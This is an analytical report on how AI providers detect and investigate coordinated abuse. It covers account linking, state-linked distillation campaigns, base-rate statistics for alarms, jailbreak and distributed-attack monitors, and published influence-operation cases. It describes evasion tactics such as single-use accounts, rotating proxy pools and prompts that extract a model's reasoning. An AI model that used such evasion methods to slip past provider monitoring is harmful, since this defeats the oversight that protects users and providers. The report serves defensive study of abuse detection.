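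A more subtle mistake is to count related evidence as independent. Colleagues who share a VPN exit probably share prompt templates too, because someone in the office wrote a good one and passed it round. A matching template might occur in one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated accounts in general, but in half of the pairs that belong to colleagues. The correct weight for the template would then be 0.7 instead of 13, and software that still used 13 would overstate the odds that one operator runs both accounts by a factor of 5,000.

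Linking accounts by payment card can implicate people whose cards were stolen. If a distillation network opens an account with a stolen card, and the card's owner already uses it to pay for the same chatbot, the two accounts match on payment card, the strongest signal in the example. An investigator should be able to tell the accounts apart by their histories, but an automatic ban would punish the victim.

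Accounts can be correctly linked to one operator without being abusive. Khilar simulated innocent customers who ran a standard set of school mathematics problems through the model from three or ten accounts, as a company might do to test it. The monitor flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real distillation. It had correctly detected that the accounts were coordinated, but the customers weren't copying the model.

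The harm from such errors depends on what the provider does next. A customer who loses an account at least knows about it and can complain. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advice on distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and be unable to find out why. The objection seems right to the extent that providers alter answers for whole clusters of accounts, because the accounts whose link to the cluster is least certain would get the same treatment as the rest.

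### ScopeCreep and single-use accounts

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation it named ScopeCreep, in which a Russian-speaking operator tried to leave almost no history on each account. The operator was developing Windows malware disguised as a popular tool that draws an aiming mark over video games. The operator signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

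Methods that wait for evidence to build up on an account fail when an operator rarely reuses accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured this effect for a different problem, the manipulation of online ratings and rankings. They kept the manipulated events the same and varied only how often the attacker reused identities. With the least reuse, their account scores separated manipulators from other accounts no better than chance, at 0.500 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure rose to 0.797 with more reuse.

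OpenAI nevertheless caught ScopeCreep through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It did not publish the number of accounts or explain how it connected them. The malware's code is a plausible link between them. The operator pasted pieces of it into ChatGPT along with error reports, revealing details of the servers that controlled the malware. Two unrelated customers would almost never be debugging the same unpublished program, so a match on the code would have a very small u.

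Some of the conversations were also suspicious on their own, which probably helped. For example, the operator asked how a program could exempt itself from Windows' built-in antivirus checks. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company hosting the code to remove it, apparently before the malware had spread widely.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest published examples of account linking involve Chinese AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

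Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts by their shared payment methods, identical behavior and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload across them. It then used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types that reached Claude by different routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Request metadata from these accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

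Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure to identify MiniMax's campaign, and checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product plans. The campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers might also try a new model on its first day, but they would be unlikely to all stop using the old one at the same time.

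In September Anthropic reported several more campaigns. Alibaba's was the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, over 17 days in June and July.

Alibaba accessed Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and home internet connections as relays. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic does not say whether it already knew about the second pool. If it did not, the case shows the importance of finding a whole operation before acting, since the ban delayed Alibaba only briefly.

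Some effort had gone into making these accounts look unrelated, but their requests contained the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic used this prompt to attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort. The prompt template in the worked example links accounts in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

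Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy networks. Shared payment cards and addresses may therefore identify the reseller that opened the accounts rather than the company that wrote the prompts. In the February cases, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

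The published totals also show why a simple limit on activity would not have found these campaigns. The averages below are calculated from figures Anthropic gave in September, except for the longer Alibaba period, whose figures come from a June 10 letter reported in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Campaign and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
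|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million | 26 |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 850 |

A limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would also stop many ordinary users. Even Zhipu's rate might look normal for a programmer whose coding agent sends a request at every step.

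The two sets of Alibaba figures differ considerably but can be partly reconciled. If the June letter covered everything up to June 5, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, which is plausible for a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter reported almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives a size only for the first pool. The second pool may have held most of the rest, or Anthropic may have revised its view of which accounts belonged to Alibaba.

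Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It had not responded to the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times either, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. SenseTime is among the companies Anthropic later accused.

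The US agencies' advisory named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development. The advisory also covers campaigns against OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, so the accusations no longer concern Anthropic alone. However, the agencies may have relied partly on what the targeted companies told them.

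China's Commerce Ministry has denied the accusations at least twice. The first time, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, it said the officials had no evidence. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published in translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes the ministry's arguments that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves. The day after the advisory, the ministry rejected the allegations again and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

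The argument about timing has some force because training takes time, but MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that collecting the answers can begin almost immediately. Whether distillation is normal does not settle whether one operator ran thousands of accounts with false identities. The ministry's first statement does not discuss the accounts. Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence that connected them but has not released the payment records or request metadata, so outsiders cannot recalculate the odds.

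## What more traffic adds to detection

Extra traffic helps a provider mainly with building and testing its detector, and with noticing operations that use only a few accounts on each service. A provider with more customers will also see more abuse, but that doesn't make its alerts more reliable, because a detector that wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand does so on a service of any size.

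### Why most alarms are false

How far a provider can trust an alarm depends partly on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of abusive accounts it flags, and on its false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags. It also depends on prevalence, the share of accounts that are actually abusive. Bayes' theorem combines them:

share of alarms that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

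Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 account in 100,000 is abusive, and that a detector flags 90% of abusive accounts and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Only 0.9% of the accounts it flags would then be abusive, no matter how many accounts the service has.

| Accounts on the service | Abusive accounts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Margin of error when measuring sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
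| 100,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | No useful estimate |
| 1 million | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | ±19 points |
| 10 million | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | ±6 points |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 900 | 100,000 | ±2 points |

Real prevalence varies a lot with the kind of abuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber activity, or about 2 per 100,000 of its 40 million customers. It attributed almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, or about 1 per 1,600 customers. These comparisons are rough because a customer can have several accounts and Anthropic can count only the abuse it found. About 36% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 1,600.

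In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this calculation to a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. If a detector caught every break-in but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting that rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the share to 66%. Sensitivity affects this share much less. If the improved detector caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. Based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson expected most people to lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

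Payment companies have an easier problem because fraud is more common. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about 1 in 1,000 payments are fraudulent and that Stripe's detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Stripe does not say what share of fraud it catches, but if it caught 90%, about 47% of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

When abuse is rare, a developer can choose not to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for this purpose. The developer can also require a second, independent sign of abuse. If a second test in the invented example were as accurate as the first, and independent of it, 89% of the accounts that both tests flagged would be abusive.

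A large provider can check whether the tests are independent. If they are, about 100 of its 100,000 false alarms from one test should also fail the other, and a much higher number would mean that the tests share a weakness. A provider with 100 false alarms should expect 0.1 to fail both. It would often see none even if the true rate were ten times higher, so it mostly has to assume that the tests are independent.

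### Learning from confirmed cases

After reviewing its alarms, the provider with 100 million accounts has about 900 confirmed cases of abuse. The provider with 100,000 accounts expects about one, and has a 41% chance of finding none.

A provider measures how well a detector works by testing it on confirmed cases of abuse. The 95% margins in the table assume that the provider can test the detector on every abusive account it has. With ten cases, a detector that catches 90% of abuse could easily appear to catch 80% or 100%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a provider needs four times as many cases to halve it. Growing from 100 million accounts to a billion would narrow the margin by little more than one percentage point.

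More traffic does not help with abuse that the provider has never found. If all its detection methods miss the same kind of operation, the provider will overestimate its sensitivity (the share of abuse it detects), no matter how many accounts it has.

False positives are easier for a small provider to measure because innocent accounts are plentiful. If it counts 100 false alarms among 100,000 accounts, it can estimate its false-positive rate at roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. But it could not confirm a rate as low as 1 in 100,000, which is about what the detector in this example would need for half of its alarms to be correct.

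The rarity of abuse can also interfere with training. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates instant payments, trained a fraud detector on data in which only 0.0056% of examples were fraudulent. The training software held back a tenth of the data and automatically ended training when results on that tenth stopped improving. The tenth contained about 440 frauds, but in six of ten runs training still ended before the detector had learned the features connected with victims. Turning off the automatic stop is a simple fix, but a developer with one or two known cases might never discover that it was needed.

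### How quickly the returns diminish

A model's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error ∝ m^β

Here m is the number of training examples and β is a negative number. Theory often gives β as −0.5, so 100 times as much data would cut the error by 90%. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that real systems follow power laws, but that researchers have to measure β for each problem. If β were −0.1, the same hundredfold increase would cut the error by only 37%. The paper also describes an earlier stage in which a model has too little data to do much better than guess.

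Some measurements show the gains from more data shrinking early. *Semi-Supervised Supply Chain Fraud Detection with Unsupervised Pre-Filtering* (2025) scored a detector on F1, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Doubling the labelled share of the data from 5% to 10% raised F1 from 0.773 to 0.817, but doubling it again raised F1 only to 0.827. The pattern is less uniform in medicine. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) covers 227 prediction problems. Many of its learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data, seemed to level off, while others were still rising. The curves were least stable when the data contained few cases of the outcome.

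*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) tested the effect of size more directly by dividing real online purchases among simulated institutions. Each institution kept a record of devices involved in confirmed fraud, to help it recognise fraud rings that used the same device with many cards. A single record covering all the purchases raised the share of ring fraud caught by 6.7 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.2 to 11.8). When the purchases were divided between two institutions, each gained about 5.3 points from its own record, and when they were divided among ten, each gained about 4.0. So an institution with roughly a tenth of the data kept about 60% of the benefit.

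The benefit was small partly because confirmation came too late. Even when confirmation took only a day, 78% of ring transactions happened before any institution had confirmed the ring, so no amount of confirmed fraud could have helped detect them.

Large payment companies report fewer signs of a limit to the gains from more data. Visa's model in *TREASURE* (2025) kept improving as researchers trained it on more cardholders' transactions, while the gains from making the model larger levelled off. Visa measured this with an index covering several payment tasks, so the result does not show how much fraud detection alone improved. Stripe found "significant" improvements from ten times as much training data but gave no figures. It also has a reason to emphasise scale, because it describes its network as its biggest strength.

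If more traffic still improves fraud detection at the scale of Visa and Stripe, it probably still improves abuse detection for AI providers. Stripe handles billions of payments, so if 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, it has millions of examples. An AI provider may have a few hundred confirmed cases of a given type of abuse, or none. Going from five examples to 500 probably improves detection much more than going from five million to 500 million.

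### Substitutes for traffic

A provider does not have to find all its examples in its own traffic. Anthropic trained the content classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on synthetic data. The paper warns that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommends including real traffic in the tests to check that the system remains practical. A small developer could follow much of this method, because the method requires only enough real traffic to check how the classifier affects ordinary customers.

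Good labels can also make up for a shortage of data. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,650 ordinary requests and 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, all from 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website. The researchers trained a detector on the earliest data with correct labels, then retrained it every week on labels it had assigned itself.

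The detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, when it started with a month of correctly labelled data. It caught 97.3% when it started with only a week. But the detector that started with a week of data also reached 99.8% when the researchers supplied correct labels every week. They considered this much human labelling too expensive for a real service. It certainly is for a provider with millions of users, but a small one might manage to label a fair part of its traffic.

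These results may not carry over to coordinated abuse. About one in six requests in the dataset was a jailbreak, and each was visible in a single prompt. Examples of coordinated groups of accounts are harder to collect, so Khilar had to simulate the campaigns added to real chat logs.

### Old examples lose value

Abusers change their methods, so a large archive gradually becomes less useful. When Piet and colleagues trained their detector on the first month of data and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

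Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured a slower decline in ordinary text. They trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts and found that after about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved that when the world keeps changing, even an unlimited supply of old data is only as useful as a finite amount of new data. A competitor with enough recent data can therefore build a more accurate model than a company with a huge archive of older data.

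This weakens the advantage of having been large for a long time much more than the advantage of being large now, because a provider with a thousand times the traffic receives roughly a thousand times as many new examples each week. If methods of abuse change quickly, a small provider may never collect enough examples of one method before abusers move to the next.

### Operations spread over many services

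Volume has a different effect when one operation uses several providers. Suppose an operator opens 1,000 accounts and spreads them at random in proportion to market share. A provider with 0.1% of the market expects one account. The number it actually gets roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen:

P(exactly k accounts) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number. If the provider investigates only when it can link five accounts, the chance that it has enough to link is about 0.4%.

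| Market share | Expected accounts | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99% | 96% | 56% |
| 1% | 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 97% |

The chance of having at least five of the accounts rises from almost nothing at a market share of 0.1% to near certainty at 1%. A provider with 30% of the market would have about 300 of them. A tenfold difference in size can therefore change the chance greatly for small providers and hardly at all for large ones. A provider that has five of the accounts still has to recognise that they belong together.

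A small provider could investigate pairs instead of groups of five, which would raise its chance to 26%. This is practical because it has few pairs of accounts, so few unrelated pairs match by coincidence. At the invented match rates used earlier for account linking, one unrelated pair in ten billion shares both a payment card and a prompt template. A service with 100,000 accounts would have an average of 0.5 such coincidences, and one with 100 million would have 500,000.

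Internet researchers have measured how much a small observer misses. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Some attackers forge random return addresses, so their victims' replies scatter across the internet and some reach the telescope. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues compared telescopes of different sizes using data from April 2025. One address block was 3.28% of the size of another but picked up 13.2% of the attack victims that the larger block did. That is more than its size would suggest, but it still missed most of the victims.

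Waiting longer can partly make up for seeing less traffic. The largest telescope needed five minutes to receive traffic from a tenth of the internet's networks. The smallest, with about 1/165 as many addresses, needed 12 hours, or 144 times as long. A small AI provider could likewise let evidence build up. Khilar shows that, in theory, abusive traffic that differs only slightly from normal traffic takes longer to detect but can still be detected. However, a provider that deletes text after 30 days cannot wait a year for evidence to build up, and the operation may have finished by then.

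The comparison with telescopes is also limited because forged addresses are roughly random, whereas people choose their AI providers. An operator who prefers one small service may put all 1,000 accounts there. That service would then have a great deal of evidence of the operation, while the other small providers would have none.

### What it means to find nothing

A small provider that searches for abuse and finds none may conclude that it has no problem. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a result proves. If n independent checks find no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking which rate p would give a 5% chance of finding nothing:

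(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Finding no abuse in 10,000 accounts therefore shows only that prevalence is probably below 1 in 3,300. If prevalence were 1 in 100,000, the provider would still have a 90% chance of finding nothing. It would need to find no abuse in 300,000 accounts to show that prevalence was probably below 1 in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that each check would recognise abuse. If the checks catch 90% of cases, the limit for 10,000 accounts rises to 1 in 3,000. If they cannot detect a certain kind of abuse at all, finding none is no evidence of how common it is.

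Similar checks provide less evidence than independent ones. Khilar ran a detector on 960 samples of harmless traffic and got no false alarms, which by the rule of three would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week shared many of the same users and topics, so Khilar treated them as 24 independent checks, which raises the upper limit to about 12%. Likewise, a provider that checks the same 10,000 accounts every month for a year gets less evidence than it would from checking 120,000 different accounts.

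If a small provider examines all 10,000 of its accounts well and finds no abuse, it knows that those accounts are clean without having to estimate. The statistical limit still applies to the wider population from which its next customers will come.

### Where a small service has an advantage

A provider with fewer accounts also has fewer alarms to review. If each takes 20 minutes, one person can review the small provider's 100 false alarms in about a week, while the large provider's 100,000 would occupy nearly 20 people for a year. A small provider could even read samples from a large share of the accounts that no detector has flagged, although it would still find fewer abusive accounts in total.

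A sudden increase of a given size is easier to notice on a small service. Suppose a small service normally gets 200 sign-ups a day and a large one gets 200,000. If people sign up independently, the daily totals typically vary by about 14 and 450 respectively. An extra 100 fake accounts would be obvious in the small service's total and invisible in the large one's. Real sign-ups vary more, for example because of advertising and school terms, but the difference between the two services would remain large.

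In experiments, harmless traffic made abuse harder to detect. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that compares conversations across accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing about 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks. Comparing accounts still helped, because a monitor that judged each conversation separately would have had to refuse 9% to catch as many.

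Khilar found a sharper decline when prompts were the only evidence. One detector caught every campaign when the campaign's accounts were 20% of the total, but none when they were 0.5%. An operation with 1,000 accounts would be 20% of a service with 5,000 accounts, but 1% of one with 100,000. This advantage may therefore exist only on very small services or against very large operations.

Khilar also calculated how many abusive accounts could escape even an ideal monitor by resembling a rare type of legitimate user. Among 100,000 accounts, about 14 could stay hidden for twelve weeks. The number grows with the square root of the total, so among 100 million accounts it would be about 440, which is a much smaller share.

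A large provider can recover some of the small provider's advantages by dividing up its traffic. If it splits its 200,000 daily sign-ups into 1,000 groups by country, network or payment method, 100 fake accounts that fall into one group will stand out there as clearly as on the small service. This produces more false alarms, since some groups will look odd by chance, and the method fails if the fake accounts are spread across many groups. A small provider has no comparable way to gain a large provider's advantages, because it lacks the additional examples that a large provider receives.

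## Investigation teams and what their published reports show

Software can group accounts that behave alike, but investigators still have to work out who runs them and why. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they do this by reading the accounts' conversations and comparing them with events elsewhere. The companies' published reports supply most of what outsiders know about organised abuse of AI models. They explain individual operations well but are a poor guide to how many exist or how many the companies miss.

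### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic divides the work into six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it where the evidence allows, disrupting it, strengthening safeguards and sharing the findings. One of its 2026 cases, which involved a single account in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, went through all six.

The lead came from INPACT, a research group whose All Eyes on Wagner project tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. When Anthropic reviewed the account, most of the content looked like a local journalist's work, but the user was a Russian speaker who supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for a radio station's news. The user also had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and asked it which of the station's staff to fire.

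The investigators then needed facts from outside Claude. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation with roots in Wagner. It assessed that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023. INPACT's work independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, then built automated detection based on the operation's behaviour.

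A provider cannot see what happens to an influence operation's material once it leaves the service, so investigators search the open web for the text. In a case linked to the Russian media network Rybar, OpenAI found that a user had generated seven tweets with one prompt, and that six X accounts had each posted a different one. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so audience size probably mattered more than the text.

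Both companies rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. The Bangui operation scored four because a radio station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it.

The companies publish little about how they staff this work. OpenAI's February 2026 report and Anthropic's September 2026 report do not give the number of investigators or the hours a case takes, so a small developer cannot use them to estimate the cost of a similar team. OpenAI described its investigations as "AI-powered" in February 2025, and Virtualization Review's *Malware, Scams, Influence Ops* (2025) reported that the company combines its own models with human expertise. Neither source includes how much of the reading the models do.

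### The police user's status reports

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT partly as a work diary. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against China's critics at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became Japan's prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments, sending Japanese politicians complaints from people posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about living costs and US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on a campaign with almost the same structure, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

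The report named a hashtag that called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont". Investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts, beginning in late October, on X, Pixiv (an art-sharing site) and Blogspot (a blogging service). In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a hashtag that meant the same thing in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags for the same video, which suggests that the operators corrected their wording.

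The user's other reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. OpenAI tried to match them with public evidence, with mixed results:

| What the user described | What OpenAI found | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The hashtag, on accounts mostly created around late October 2025 | Whether the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support |
| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed over 20 dissidents' personal details | A site with that name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 | How the site affected the dissidents |
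| A false claim that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 Voice of America report on fake obituaries, and an X account posing as his funeral committee | Who ran the X account |
| Thousands of complaints to X about the critic Hui Bo | A restriction on his account, and many lookalike accounts | Whether the operators filed the complaints, and whether these caused the restriction |
| Fake dissident accounts on the social network Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on the same day | Who created them |
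| Operators posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No matching public evidence | The whole episode |

Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. Journalists had covered the fake obituaries two years earlier, so a person with no connection to the campaign could have described them. The hashtag is more convincing because hardly anyone had seen it when the user mentioned it. An X account that used it in November had also posted insults in January about two other targets named in the user's reports, the dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Meta had already attributed Spamouflage, the older operation behind the website, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

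The evidence for the campaign's scale comes almost entirely from the user. The user's reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. An official reporting to superiors may exaggerate, but some of the figures were unflattering. According to one report, fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign's videos about Takaichi had no more than four views each when OpenAI checked.

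The posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its own models, so a search for ChatGPT-generated text would have missed them. Investigators knew what to search for only because the user had asked for help with paperwork.

### Dark Clark

Paperwork was also central to Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI described on October 8, 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran them. OpenAI named the operation after Mia Clark, the invented head of a front organisation called the Social Research Center.

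The centre claimed to study relations between India and Latin America, and its local employees did interview experts in the region and write original reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The newsletter writer Lautman notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre.

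A classifier looking for propaganda would have found little in those articles. OpenAI inferred that the Russians controlled the centre, rather than just watching or working for it, because they had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals. This detail comes from NBC News, as relayed in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*.

The operators' reports also described deceptions in several countries. In Peru, they claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russia has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They said some schools complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that Peruvian and Polish media published stories about the events, and Lautman adds that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

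In Ecuador, the operators claimed that emails from a forged address had persuaded schools to hold a ceremony pledging loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* reports that OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian media and a denial from the education ministry. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators circulated a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

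OpenAI rated the operation five on the Breakout Scale because it had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI had not rated any earlier operation that high.

Internal reports are an unreliable measure of success, however, and OpenAI could see these operators inflating theirs. According to CNA, they had ChatGPT search for local events that they could present as their own work, whether or not they had played any part in them. News stories and official denials show that an event took place or that a rumour spread, but not who was responsible, so OpenAI needed other evidence to connect each event to the operators.

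This problem also affects attribution. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology, and the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI could not determine whether Dark Clark was part of Politology or a rival that was watching it and claiming its work.

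In July 2026, outside researchers at INPACT published subscription invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic, so they may concern the same operation as the Bangui account. However, Lautman notes that the investigation did not establish a connection to Dark Clark.

### What the investigators needed

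The published reports do not show that high traffic helped either of OpenAI's investigations once it was under way. The police user had one account, and the important evidence was in that account's text and on public websites. OpenAI may have needed its traffic to notice that account or to group the Dark Clark accounts together, but the reports do not explain how it did either.

Investigators needed to read the users' languages well. OpenAI's other recent Russian case, described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), concerned the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. An article on the institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer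 would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so OpenAI concluded that someone had machine-translated a Slavic text.

Checking outside facts can be slow, but anyone with the time can do it. OpenAI examined 36 of the Burke Institute's articles and found that 34 were copies. The institute also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute. In another case, a commentator on African politics supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the university's library and found no trace of him.

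Sometimes the best evidence is the infrastructure outside the AI service. Anthropic found a Claude account used to write for about 70 fake news sites. Someone had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks, and all the sites shared one hosting set-up. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. An outside researcher could have discovered that the sites were connected, but Anthropic could also link them to a Claude account. It traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

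Many users made attribution easier by revealing who they were. Users in three Iranian operations reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation, and their documents had official footers.

Experience also helps investigators. OpenAI recognised the police user's website because it had investigated the site in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published that year, that its investigations were possible partly because social media platforms and independent researchers had already published so much about these groups. A new team can read that work for free, but it will need time to learn to recognise the operations described there.

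### What the published counts measure

OpenAI's count of over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 averages about two a month. A case can involve one account, as with the police user, or a large cluster. The total therefore reflects how many investigations OpenAI completed and chose to publish, and is a poor guide to the number of abusive accounts.

Anthropic's largest published sample, in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score.

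About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Over the year, attackers used Claude less for getting into systems and more for what they did afterwards.

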